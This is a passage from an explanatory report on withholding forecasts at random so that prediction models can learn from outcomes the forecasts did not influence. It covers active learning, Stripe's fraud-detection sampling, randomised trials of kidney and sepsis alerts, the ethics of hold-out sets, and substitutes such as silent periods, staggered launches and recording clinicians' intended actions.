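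In active learning, the learner decides which labels to collect. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) gives a method that also applies to withholding forecasts. The method handles each new case as follows.

1. It calculates a probability *p* from the features of the case and all earlier labels.
2. It flips a coin that comes up heads with probability *p*, and collects the label only on heads.
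3. It gives a collected label the weight 1/*p*.
4. It selects the candidate forecaster with the lowest weighted loss so far.

The weighted loss is right on average for any rule that keeps *p* above zero, as *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) also notes. Beygelzimer and colleagues keep every candidate whose weighted loss is close to the best, and set *p* to the largest difference in loss that any two of these candidates could have on the case. This also limits the noise, because the difference in loss between two remaining candidates is never larger than the *p* it is divided by.

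Suppose two candidates remain in the original version of the hypothetical service. One gives the riskiest tenth a 10% risk, the other gives it 8%, and they agree on everything else. If an event occurs, their Brier scores differ by 0.92² − 0.9², or about 0.036, so *p* is 3.6% in that tenth and zero elsewhere. The service would withhold about 3,600 forecasts a year. It needs 7,060 cases from that group, a tenth of the 70,600 in the earlier power calculation, and would collect them in about two years instead of seven.

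Either method would still lead to about 140 preventable events while collecting those 7,060 cases, because warnings prevent events only in the riskiest tenth. The active rule gives the answer sooner and avoids withholding forecasts that nobody would have acted on.

Beygelzimer and colleagues show that, under some conditions on the candidates and the loss, the expected number of labels over *T* cases is roughly *L*\**T* + √(*T* ln *K*), where *K* is the number of candidates and *L*\* is the average loss of the best one. No active learner can avoid the first term. If forecasts of a 2% event could only be "yes" or "no", the best forecaster would always forecast "no" and be wrong in 2% of cases. Ignoring constants, the method would keep collecting labels for about 2% of cases, twice the service's uniform rate. Active learning saves the most labels when the features nearly determine the outcome,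 which is rarely true of the events that people want warnings about.

### Rates that fall over time

Early labels are the most useful when the world is stable, so operators could start with a high ε and lower it. Active learning does this automatically because the remaining candidates disagree less as labels accumulate. When ε depends only on the date and nothing drifts, weighting cases by 1/ε is unnecessary and reduces the effective sample size. For example, if a service withholds 1% of its forecasts in the first year and 0.1% in the second, for a total of 11,000 cases, weighting would reduce the effective sample size to about 3,600.

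Drift limits how far ε can fall, because the guarantee that the best candidate survives assumes that every case comes from the same distribution. A candidate that the method discarded in the first year could be the best by the third. If the survivors all forecast 8% for the riskiest tenth of cases when its risk has risen to 13%, they don't disagree, so *p* is zero and no withheld case will reveal the error.

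A fixed schedule has the same weakness. If drift is one percentage point a year, as in the earlier example, a service that settles at ε = 0.1% eventually loses 55% of its advantage over a constant forecast, and one that settles at about 0.04% loses all of it. Operators can lower ε to a floor based on the expected drift, and raise it again after a visible change such as a new treatment. Detecting the change from the withheld cases would take too long, because the service withholds the fewest forecasts when ε is at its floor.

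### Letting suspect payments through

Stripe, a payments company, has used score-dependent rates to train its fraud detector. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk, Manapat describes a model that scores each payment from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 50. Nobody learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. A model retrained after a year of blocking, with the same features and algorithm, did much worse than its predecessor. Manapat says fraudsters do adapt, but that this was not the reason for such a large drop. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another Stripe talk, Senthil Nathan lists this problem as one of three major ones in building the system.

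Stripe's remedy is to let a random share of the suspect payments through. Payments that score below 50 go through anyway, so their outcomes need no correction. Manapat's first example uses invented numbers and a flat rate of 5%. Of 1,000,000 payments, 100,000 score above 50, and the system lets 5,000 of those through. If 4,000 of the 5,000 are fraudulent, each represents 20 frauds, so the model would have caught about 80,000. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50, so the model catches 89% of all fraud. Real fraud is much rarer, at about one payment in 1,000 according to Stripe's *How we built it*.

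A flat rate spends much of the budget for deliberate losses on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore lets through a larger share of payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at a score of 100. It records each payment's probability of being let through and weights the payment by one over that probability when training and evaluating new models.

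This direction agrees with the σ/√*c* rule. If the loss from letting a payment through is proportional to its chance *p* of being fraudulent, the best rate is again proportional to √(1 − *p*), which falls sharply as *p* approaches 1. If the score is read as a percentage chance of fraud, a payment scored 99 should get through about a seventh as often as one scored 51. Manapat's illustrative rates of 5% at a score of 50 and 0.01% at 100 differ by a factor of 500.

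Rates that steep made the results unstable. Stripe tracked its model's accuracy over a rolling 90-day window, and the figures jumped whenever a single payment with a weight of 10,000 entered or left it. This happened because one such payment sharply reduces the effective sample size. Adding it to 5,000 payments with a weight of 20 each reduces the effective sample size from 5,000 to about 119.

Payments are also not independent, since a fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row. Manapat recommends making one random decision for each checkout session, so that either every attempt goes through or none does. A warning service that sends repeated forecasts about the same person would have to withhold all of them or none.

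## What harm comes to people whose warnings are withheld?

A person whose warning is withheld loses whatever good the warning would have done. Randomised trials of some hospital alerts have found no clear benefit, and at two hospitals patients did better without the alert. When warnings do work, withholding some at random harms a few people so that others get better forecasts.

### The extra events and who suffers them

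The expected number of extra events is

withheld cases × event rate × share of events the forecast would have caught × share of those that action would have prevented.

In the hypothetical service, people act only on forecasts for the riskiest tenth of cases, where half of all events occur, and acting prevents a fifth of those events. At ε = 1%, withholding forecasts causes 10,000 withheld cases × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 20 extra events a year. All 20 occur among the roughly 1,000 withheld cases from the riskiest tenth, whose risk rises from 8% to 10%, so one in 50 of these people suffers an event that a warning would have prevented. The other 9,000 withheld cases are not harmed, because no one would have acted on their forecasts.

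An inaccurate forecaster spreads harm over many more people than withholding does. Naive updating would cause about 110 extra events a year among the 100,000 cases in the riskiest tenth, or about one in 900. Withholding 1% of forecasts cuts the total to about 40, but a person in the riskiest tenth whose forecast is withheld bears about 18 times the extra risk that naive updating would have imposed.

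The last factor in the formula is the least certain, because staff may ignore a warning or respond to it badly. If their response does more harm than good, the factor is negative and withholding the warning protects people.

### Trials of kidney alerts

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about 15% of hospital patients. It has no symptoms of its own, and staff record it in fewer than half of cases, so many hospitals have installed automatic alerts. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested one on 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. For 3,059 patients, chosen at random by the records system, a pop-up with a link for ordering tests appeared when a doctor or other prescriber opened the chart. For the other 2,971, the system logged a "silent" alert that nobody treating the patient saw. This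 is random withholding with ε near one half, except that the alert reports a condition the patient already has.

Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with visible alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. The confidence interval for the relative risk was 0.93 to 1.13. The alerts changed what staff did slightly. For example, 38.4% of patients with visible alerts got an order for an intravenous drip within a day, compared with 34.8% of the others.

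At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with visible alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 patients with silent ones (8.6%). If the alerts caused this difference, withholding them saved about 27 lives in the silent group. At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with visible alerts, but the difference could be due to chance.

Wilson and colleagues planned to compare the hospitals, but chose to split them into teaching and non-teaching after seeing the data, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for further study. The evidence for real harm is still fairly strong. A gap in deaths this large would rarely arise by chance (P = 0.003), and the death rate at the same two hospitals in the two years before the trial was also 8.6%. None of the explanations they tested, including extra fluids and staff fatigue from too many alerts, accounted for the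 deaths. They suggest that alerts may distract staff from more important care or push them to act when they shouldn't.

Other trials of kidney alerts have also been disappointing. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* lists ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better outcomes, and three randomised trials, which found less benefit and possibly some harm. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but fewer patients' injuries got worse. More specific advice may work better. According to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022), a later randomised trial with more than 5,000 patients alerted staff when patients were taking drugs that could further damage their kidneys. Staff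 stopped significantly more of these drugs, and outcomes improved in one subgroup.

### Trials of sepsis alerts

Early treatment matters in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so a warning has a better chance of helping. The largest trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024), took place in five Saudi hospitals. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts without the intervention and groups of wards switch to it in random order. Until a ward switched, the system generated alerts but did not show them to staff.

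Of 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 patients on wards with silent alerts. After statistical adjustment, the visible alerts appeared to cut the risk of death by 15%, with a confidence interval from 7% to 23%. The trial needed the adjustment because the patients with visible alerts mostly came later, during the covid-19 pandemic. Critical Care Reviews notes that 11.8% of them had a covid-19 diagnosis at admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The estimated benefit therefore depends heavily on the statistical model.

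Before adjustment, slightly more patients in the trial died with visible alerts than without them. The adjusted estimate is one death prevented per 206 patients, which would be a large effect if it is real. Even after adjustment, patients with visible alerts were also more likely to start dialysis, to need emergency resuscitation and to catch a bowel infection linked to antibiotics. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that the trial should not change practice, but it wrongly describes the unadjusted result as one death prevented per 1,000 patients.

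Smaller randomised trials have found that alerts speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which a warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist reduced the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. In a Thai trial with 574 patients, a machine-learning alert raised the share treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

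Pooled results look more favourable. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies and reports a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. But in studies that compare a hospital before and after it introduces an alert, a general improvement in care can look like an effect of the alert. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a non-randomised study of the records of 718,000 patients of Britain's National Health Service, found lower odds of death after hospitals introduced sepsis screening. Once the researchers adjusted for existing trends, the improvement was significant in only two of the three hospital groups that had adopted screening.

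Withholding sepsis alerts could therefore cause anything from no harm to one death in about 200 patients. A hospital that withheld some of its alerts at random would gradually learn where its own wards fell in that range, provided the alerts stayed hidden. Some alerts were seen in the Saudi trial, where nurses acknowledged them for about 12% of the patients in the silent group who triggered them, probably because some patients changed wards.

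### Trials of weather forecasts

Weather forecasts differ from medical alerts because warning people about rain does not change whether it rains. A rainfall forecaster can therefore learn from every case, and needs to withhold some forecasts only to predict the damage or to measure whether the forecasts help. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomised 250 Indian villages and gave farmers in some of them an early forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who got worse news than they expected planted less land, while those who got better news spent more on their crops. Farmers without a forecast lost information they would have used.

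### The ethical objections

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine the medical ethics of withholding in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. They consider a score that already helps patients, so whether alerts work is not in question.

Beneficence, the duty to act for the patient's good, requires a doctor to use an accurate score when one is available, so withholding it breaks the duty to that patient. But a medical regulator who applies the same principle to all patients would favour random withholding, because it keeps the score accurate. Non-maleficence, the duty not to cause harm, creates a similar conflict, because doctors can miss a disease when a score is withheld or when an outdated score underestimates the risk. Consent doesn't resolve these conflicts, since Chislett and colleagues think some withholding would be too dangerous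 even for volunteers.

Withholding a score affects autonomy, the patient's right to make informed decisions, because a patient without a score can still have every treatment but knows less when choosing among them. Doctors are also expected to be truthful, and a patient who doesn't know about the withheld set would reasonably assume that the doctor is using every available tool. In Britain, the law does not necessarily require consent for training a score on patients' records, and doctors may use a score without asking the patient. Withholding one is different because it serves other people's interests, so Chislett and colleagues think it may need consent on ethical grounds.

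Justice concerns how the benefits and burdens of withholding warnings are shared. A group that is over-represented among the people whose warnings are withheld bears more of the harm, while the next version of the score may be less accurate for a group that is under-represented.

Clinical trials usually justify randomisation by equipoise, which is real doubt about which treatment is better. A withheld set cannot rely on this justification once a score is known to work, because patients are then known to do better with it. There is no reason to use a score that does not prevent harm. Equipoise could hold only when hospitals first introduce the score, before they know its effect. Trials are also run to gain new knowledge, whereas a withheld set is meant to keep an existing service from getting worse.

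The alert trials suggest that this early period of doubt often lasts much longer than it should. Health systems in America and Britain introduced kidney alerts without good evidence that they helped patients. Withholding such alerts at random is an overdue trial, with the usual justification for one. Withholding a warning becomes harder to justify as the trial evidence that it works gets stronger.

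### Who goes without

Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to choose the withheld set:

| | Individuals at random | Clusters at random | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has no score | Scattered patients, often with the same doctor as patients who have one | All patients of some hospitals or areas | People who agree to go without |
| Consent | No | No | Yes, and they can withdraw it |
| Bias in the data | None beyond chance | Small if the clusters are typical | Likely |
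| Main ethical problem | Unequal care from the same doctor | Care depends on where people live | Less accurate scores for everyone else |

Randomizing whole clusters, such as hospitals, lets doctors treat all their patients alike and use all the information they have. But it makes the data noisier, as measured by the design effect, and the selected hospitals may serve poorer or sicker areas.

Relying on volunteers solves the problem of consent but can defeat the purpose of withholding. In the earlier example, half of the riskiest tenth have an unrecorded danger sign that raises their risk from 5% to 15%. If people with the sign are half as likely to volunteer as the others, they make up a third of the volunteers, and the measured rate is 8.3% instead of 10%. That is almost as far off as the 8% from naive updating. Researchers could balance the volunteers by age or sex, but they can't correct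 for differences that nobody has recorded.

### SPARRA and the Epic sepsis model

SPARRA, a score used in Scotland, estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission over the next year. GPs can look up the scores, which are updated monthly, and may offer closer follow-up to high-scoring patients. Chislett and colleagues think withholding scores may be defensible here because the danger is rarely immediate, the score is a small part of the GP's decision, and any harm is likely to be minimal. Everyone else would benefit from a score trained on outcomes it had not influenced.

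The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the risk is high. The patients are already ill, and a missed alert could be fatal. Asking them for consent would be unethical because they are in no condition to decide freely. Chislett and colleagues conclude that withholding these alerts, with or without consent, would be "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics".

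*Learning from Forecasts Withheld at Random* acknowledges the opposing argument that an inaccurate sepsis score also does more harm than an inaccurate admission score, but does not consider this argument strong enough. It predicts that, in general, inaccurate scores do the most harm where going without a score is most dangerous, so operators have the most to gain from a withheld set where it is hardest to justify.

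Their verdict on the Epic model assumes that the alerts save lives. The Saudi trial hid similar alerts from staff for tens of thousands of ward patients, and their unadjusted death rate was no higher than that of patients whose alerts were shown. The trial tested the alerts before the wards relied on them, which is easier to defend than taking away alerts that staff already use. Still, a hospital that has never tested its sepsis alerts can't be sure that withholding them would harm anyone.

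### The case against refusing

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that withholding a score looks hard to defend, but argue that in many circumstances it would be unethical not to withhold it from some people. Doing so confines most of the harm from inaccurate forecasts to that group, while the alternatives make the score less accurate for the whole population. If everyone must receive a score, they say, operators have to accept a less accurate one. They think withholding is easiest to accept for conditions such as tooth decay, which are not life-threatening and which existing practice often identifies well.

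In the paper's pre-eclampsia example, a woman's risk is 2.354% if her score is withheld and 2.034% otherwise. The difference is about one extra case for every 310 women whose scores are withheld, or about 40 extra cases among 12,684 such pregnancies. Correcting the mismatch between the example's two base rates lowers the 40 extra cases to about 10.

Adding up harm across people hides how unequally it falls, but people do not know beforehand whether the service will withhold their forecast. In the hypothetical service at ε = 1%, a person in the riskiest tenth has a 1% chance of bearing an extra risk of two percentage points, which averages 0.02 points. The remaining inaccuracy adds another 0.02, for a total of 0.04. Naive updating would add 0.11 points, so everyone in the riskiest tenth would do better to choose random withholding before the draw.

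This argument is stronger for some services than others. A person who gets a new forecast every year may lose a warning in one year and benefit from better forecasts in the next. A woman usually gets one pre-eclampsia score per pregnancy, so withholding hers mostly helps women who become pregnant later. She has benefited from earlier women whose scores were withheld, but she never agreed to have hers withheld in return.

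Chislett and colleagues also recognise that refusing to withhold warnings has drawbacks. Operators can let a score go out of date, update it without a withheld set, or update it with one, and every choice violates at least one ethical principle. The researchers conclude that the harms must be weighed case by case and that greater total benefit may not be enough to justify withholding without consent.

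### Oversight and stopping rules

The kidney trial had the safeguards of a well-run experiment, but they did not prevent the apparent harm. Two ethics committees approved it as minimal risk and waived consent, because the alert seemed unlikely to affect patients' welfare and telling the control patients about their condition would have spoiled the comparison. An outside safety board reviewed the data four times and made one formal interim analysis, halfway through recruitment. Under the guidelines, hospitals were to stop if the interim analysis showed harm with a P value of 0.005 or less, or benefit at 0.001 or less.

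The board did not analyse the data separately for each hospital, and in the pooled data the alerts looked harmless. Even a separate analysis might not have stopped the trial in time, because the final P value for the main outcome at the two non-teaching hospitals was 0.006, just short of the limit for harm. Only the P value for deaths, 0.003, crossed the limit, and it was calculated from the complete data. According to Coons, a later study by Wilson will include an interim safety analysis at the non-teaching hospitals. Wilson now thinks that programmes that seem obviously good can have unintended consequences and "deserve closer evaluation".

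A service that withholds forecasts needs a stopping rule that covers both harm and benefit from warnings. The operators should stop sending warnings if people do better without them, and withhold fewer if warnings prevent many more events than expected. Suppose a new treatment lets warnings halve the risk in the riskiest tenth, from 10% to 5%. At ε = 1%, the gap would have an even chance of reaching the 0.005 limit after about 280 withheld cases from that group, which takes three and a half months. By then about 14 people would have suffered events that warnings could have prevented. The original gap of two points would take almost two years to reach the same limit. Checking the data repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm, so the operators should set the number of checks in advance.

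Regulators could require such rules, but the regulatory systems that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe were designed for other purposes. The European Union treated every update to a risk score as a new product that needed approval. American regulators were moving towards letting developers update a score without seeking approval each time, so the bias from naive updating could go unnoticed.

### Releasing urgent warnings

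Emergency release lets staff or an automatic rule reveal a withheld warning when the danger seems too great. It protects the people who most need a warning, but it can badly bias the data if operators then drop the released cases.

In the riskiest tenth, half of the cases have the unrecorded danger sign. At ε = 1%, the service withholds about 500 forecasts for people with the sign and 500 for people without it. If staff ask to see 80% of the withheld forecasts for people with the sign, and the operators remove these 400 cases from the withheld set, 100 cases with the sign and 500 without it remain. These should have about 40 events, a rate of 6.7%. The true rate is 10%, so this estimate is further from the true rate than the 8% from naive updating.

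Keeping the released cases in the withheld set reduces the bias. If the released warnings lower the risk of those 400 people by a fifth, from 15% to 12%, they will have 48 events, and the overall rate will be 8.8%. Trial statisticians call this approach intention to treat, because it keeps people in the group they were assigned to. Arabi and colleagues analysed patients by their first ward, even if they later moved. The estimate is still too low, but apart from sampling error, it is a reliable minimum as long as warnings never increase the risk.

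A second random draw could remove the bias completely. Staff would record the danger sign when they asked for a forecast, and the system would release 80% of the requested forecasts at random. Each of the 100 requested forecasts that stayed hidden would count as five cases, which would give the correct rate of 10%. With this weighting, the 600 hidden cases would be only as informative as about 330 equally weighted ones. The service would also have to withhold forecasts from 100 people whose doctors had asked for them, which would be very hard to defend.

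An automatic rule based only on recorded information, such as always showing forecasts above 20%, is easier to defend. The operators know exactly which cases it excludes, and their estimates for the other cases are unbiased, but they learn nothing about the highest risks.

If a rule always reveals urgent warnings, a doctor who knows the rule can infer that a withheld forecast was not urgent. The doctor may then feel reassured and do less for the patient, so the outcome is no longer what would have happened without the forecaster.

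Of the arrangements that Chislett and colleagues discuss, using volunteers who can withdraw consent is the closest to emergency release, because the volunteers can get their score whenever they ask. Those who ask probably have the most reason to worry, so removing them would bias the data in the same way.

### How the public sees randomised policies

People may object to withholding forecasts at random even when it does little harm. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants on topics including healthcare and poverty. People often rated a randomised comparison of two policies as less appropriate than imposing either policy on everyone without a test. People with more education and professionals in the relevant fields objected just as strongly.

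Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn challenged this interpretation in *The minimum mean paradox* (2019). Suppose half of the participants give policy A five points and policy B two, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3.5. If everyone rates the experiment as low as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 2, although nobody objects to randomisation. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) responded by asking the same people to rate both policies and the experiment, and still found some who approved of both policies but objected to the experiment.

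The disagreement matters less for a warning known to work. Most people would probably object to a policy of warning nobody, so both accounts predict that they would oppose withholding some warnings at random. The evidence is more relevant to untested alerts, where people might accept either showing them to everyone or showing them to nobody, but still object to choosing between those policies at random.

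Chislett and colleagues warn that withholding scores without consent could damage trust in the health system, and recommend involving patients and doctors in the design. Wilson and colleagues did not involve patients in planning the kidney trial, partly because few people know much about the condition. Patients would probably be angrier if they learned about a withheld set only after someone had been harmed than if they had helped set its rules.

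## What can be done where no warning may be withheld?

Operators who may not withhold any warning can still learn something about outcomes unaffected by forecasts, but every substitute for random withholding either goes out of date, covers only part of the population, or depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The most promising substitute is to record what people intend to do before they see the forecast. If its assumptions hold, this can give more precise estimates than a large withheld set.

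### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the hypothetical service launched a few years ago, when the untouched risk in the riskiest tenth of cases was 10%, and its forecaster still forecasts 10% for these cases. People can take a precaution that lowers their risk. The table describes two situations the operators could now be in.

| Riskiest tenth of cases | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who take the precaution after a warning | 80% | 80% |
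| Share who would take it without a warning | 40% | 40% |
| Risk with the precaution | 7% | 4% |
| Risk without the precaution | 12% | 24% |
| Event rate among shown cases | 8% | 8% |
| Untouched risk | 10% | 16% |

In world A, nothing has changed since launch, while in world B the danger has grown and the precaution works better. The event rate among shown cases in world B is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 24% = 8%, and the untouched risk is 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 24% = 16%.

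If the operators record only features, forecasts and outcomes, the two worlds produce the same data, however many cases there are. Retraining on shown cases would give a forecast of 8% in both. Keeping the old forecast of 10% would be right in world A and six points too low in world B. More generally, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) prove in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that, without further assumptions, features and outcomes collected while a forecaster is in use cannot determine what the risk would be without the forecaster.

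Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the operators know how many events a perfect score would prevent and how quickly this benefit shrinks as the score's squared error grows. This knowledge gives an equation that links the score's average error to the average number of events it prevents. But each kind of case has its own unknown risk, and one equation is not enough to determine them all.

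For example, suppose the score forecasts a 10% risk for two groups of equal size, and both have an event rate of 9% while the score is in use. The untouched risk could be 14% in the first group and 10% in the second, or the reverse. The average error and the average number of prevented events are the same in both cases, so the equation can't show which group needs the higher forecast.

Old untouched outcomes would settle the question only if the operators knew exactly how the risk had drifted since, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that drift is usually unpredictable. They conclude that a withheld set is the most principled approach when nobody records the interventions. Each substitute has to add some other information:

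| Substitute | Information it adds | Can it tell world A from world B? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent period before launch | Untouched outcomes from before launch | No, because the change came later |
| Launching site by site | Untouched outcomes at sites still waiting | Only if the change comes during the rollout |
| Comparison at an alert cutoff | Untouched outcomes just below the cutoff | Only for cases near the cutoff |
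| Recorded actions | Separate event rates for people who did and did not take the precaution | Yes, if no unrecorded factor affects both the choice and the risk |
| Recorded intentions as well | How many people would take the precaution without a warning | Yes, on the same condition, and it also gives the untouched risk |
| Higher of the old and retrained scores | Nothing beyond the old score | No, it gives 10% in both |

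### A silent period before launch

In a silent period, the system makes and stores forecasts but shows them to no one until launch, so they cannot affect outcomes. Three months would give the hypothetical service 250,000 clean labels, as many as 25 years of withholding at ε = 1%. If the forecaster were already well trained, the delay would also lead to about 500 preventable events, the same number as 25 years of withholding. If it still needed training, the delay would lead to far fewer because it would have no useful warnings to give.

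Records from before the launch may contain the same outcomes as a silent period would, but a silent period also stores each case's features as the live system receives them, so later corrections to the records cannot leak into the forecasts.

No new clean labels arrive after the launch, and the existing ones become outdated. If the risk in the riskiest tenth drifts by one percentage point a year, the forecaster will be wrong by two points after two years, leading to about 110 extra events a year, as many as naive updating causes. After five years, there would be about 700 extra events a year, more than a third of those the service could prevent.

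Some risks drift more slowly. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) fitted a model to Scottish health records from before May 2014 and tested it at five dates up to May 2017. They found no significant loss of accuracy when they recalculated each person's score from current records, but scores left unchanged gradually became less accurate. However, doctors could see an earlier score throughout, so this is evidence that outcomes were stable when scores were shown, not that they would have been stable without them.

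A silent period works only before the first launch. If operators later run a replacement forecaster silently while people act on the old one, the old forecasts still influence the outcomes. Withholding all warnings for another three months would produce clean labels, but that is not an option where no warning may be withheld.

### Launching site by site

A service that covers many hospitals or towns can launch in one after another. The sites still waiting provide outcomes that the forecasts haven't affected, and operators can compare them with outcomes at launched sites over the same months. If the hypothetical service launched at a steady rate over a year across 100 sites of equal size, half of that year's forecasts would go unseen, which would give 500,000 clean labels. About 1,000 events would occur that a simultaneous launch would have prevented. If installation and training would take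 a year anyway, collecting the labels would cause no additional events.

However, even a correlation of 0.001 between cases at the same site gives a design effect of about 7.7, so the 500,000 labels are as informative as about 65,000 independent ones. Withholding at ε = 1% would still take more than six years to produce that many. Chislett and colleagues describe the exact comparison of sample sizes between random and clustered withholding as an open problem.

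The order of launch should be random, because sites that volunteer to go first may be better run than the others. Even then, cases at sites that have launched come mostly from later months than cases at sites that haven't, which is why the Saudi sepsis trial needed a statistical adjustment.

After the last site launches, there are no new clean labels. By then the operators will have learned that the warnings lower the risk by two points in the riskiest tenth, and they can add those two points to the event rate among shown cases in later years. In world A, this gives the correct 10%. In world B, the warnings now lower the risk by eight points, so the corrected figure of 10% is six points too low.

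A staggered launch of a new forecast version can show whether it leads to fewer events than the old one. It can't show the risk without warnings, because every site still gets one version or the other. Permanently leaving a few sites without warnings would show that risk, but that would mean withholding them.

### Cases near an alert cutoff

Some services send an alert only when the forecast passes a cutoff. The forecast then does not affect outcomes below the cutoff, as long as staff do not take the absence of an alert as reassurance. If the hypothetical service sent alerts only for the riskiest tenth of cases, it would get 900,000 clean labels a year without withholding any alert, but none would come from the cases where warnings matter most.

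Labels from cases below the cutoff can reveal drift that affects everyone. If all risks rose by the same factor, the roughly 10,000 events a year among these cases would be enough to estimate that factor to within about 1%. Drift confined to the riskiest tenth would not show up in these labels.

Operators can also estimate the alerts' effect near the cutoff by comparing outcomes just above and just below it. A simple comparison understates the effect, because cases above the cutoff had a higher risk to begin with. Suppose the cutoff is 5% and alerts prevent a fifth of events. The event rate is then about 4.5% among cases with forecasts between 4% and 5%, and 4.4% among those with forecasts between 5% and 6%, so the alerts look almost useless.

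A regression discontinuity design avoids this mistake by fitting a line to the outcomes on each side and comparing the two lines at the cutoff itself. There the lower line is at 5% and the upper line is at 4%, which gives the correct effect of one point. Fitting the lines roughly doubles the standard error, from 0.3 to 0.6 points, so after one year the effect would usually not be statistically significant. The estimate is still about as precise as one obtained by withholding 1,600 forecasts close to the cutoff.

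The comparison provides little information about cases far from the cutoff. Suppose that alerts prevent a fifth of events among people at the cutoff, who have a 5% risk, but half among people with a 30% risk. The event rate in the high-risk group is then 15%. If operators corrected that rate using the effect they measured at the cutoff, they would estimate that the risk without alerts was about 19% instead of 30%.

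### Recording what people did

If the service records who takes the precaution, its operators can tell the two worlds apart. In world A, they will see event rates of 7% with the precaution and 12% without it. In world B, they will see 4% and 24%. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) argue for this kind of modelling in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success*.

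The forecaster could use these records by predicting, instead of the untouched risk, the risk for a person who takes no precaution, which is 12% in world A and 24% in world B. That risk does not depend on how many people respond to warnings, so the forecaster's warnings would not distort its training data. In world A, 20,000 people a year see a warning and take no precaution, and their outcomes measure the 12% with a standard error of 0.23 points. Outcomes in the 1,000 cases where the service would withhold a forecast from this group at ε = 1% measure the untouched risk with a standard error of 0.95 points.

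The more persuasive the warnings are, the fewer people will ignore them. If 99% of people took the precaution, only 1,000 would be left, and the standard error would be about one percentage point. Those 1,000 would also be an unusual group, and their reasons for ignoring the warning might be connected to their risk.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues object that, as in the pre-eclampsia example, the records may contain no similar untreated patients, or unrecorded differences may explain why some patients went untreated. Assigning treatments at random would remove both problems, but they consider it even worse than withholding a score, because it would force patients to have one treatment or the other. Patients whose scores are withheld still get their doctor's best judgement.

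Complete records are also hard to obtain. A doctor shown a high score may see the patient more often, order tests sooner or consider a new treatment, and these responses may not be clearly recorded. Chislett and colleagues say that most UK healthcare settings lack the digital infrastructure to record interventions.

### Asking before showing the forecast

Recorded actions are still not enough to estimate the untouched risk, because that risk also depends on how many people would have taken the precaution without a warning. Boeken and colleagues suggest having doctors record the treatment they intend to give before they see the forecast and make the final decision. The operators then estimate the untouched risk in three steps.

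1. They use the shown cases to estimate the risk for each combination of features and actions.
2. They collect the intended actions for a sample of cases, before anyone sees the forecast.
3. They assign each sampled case the risk that matches its features and intended action, and train the new forecaster on these estimated risks.

In world A, 40% of the sample intend to take the precaution, so the estimate is 0.4 × 7% + 0.6 × 12%, or 10%. In world B, the same calculation gives 16%. Boeken and colleagues call this procedure repeated regression, because it fits one model to the real outcomes and a second model to the first model's estimates.

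This method needs very few questions. In world A, asking about 1,000 randomly chosen cases in the riskiest tenth gives a standard error of 0.16 points. A withheld set would need about 34,000 cases, a third of the group, to be as precise. The sample is used only to estimate how many people would act without a warning, and the outcomes come from all 100,000 shown cases.

The method also works in reverse before a launch. One doctor sees the forecast and says what they would prescribe, while another, who has not seen it, decides the actual treatment. Researchers can then estimate how the forecaster would change outcomes before it affects any patient.

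Boeken and colleagues prove that the method requires the recorded information to account for the forecast's whole effect on the outcome and for any other factor that influences both the action and the outcome. Every intended action must also be one that some similar people take after seeing the forecast.

Unrecorded danger signs can ruin the correction. In the earlier example, an unrecorded sign raises the untouched risk from 5% to 15% for half of the riskiest tenth, and we assume here that the precaution halves the risk. Without a forecast, half of the people with the sign take the precaution and nobody else does. After a warning, 80% of people with the sign take it, and so do 40% of the others.

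Warnings then lower the event rate from 10% to 8%, as before. Among shown cases, the rate is 7.5% for people who took the precaution and 8.75% for those who did not. These rates are close because the people who took it were more often in danger to begin with. Without a warning, 25% of people would take it, so the corrected estimate is 0.25 × 7.5% + 0.75 × 8.75%, or 8.4%. This removes only about a fifth of the bias from naive updating. If staff also recorded the sign, the method would give the correct 10%.

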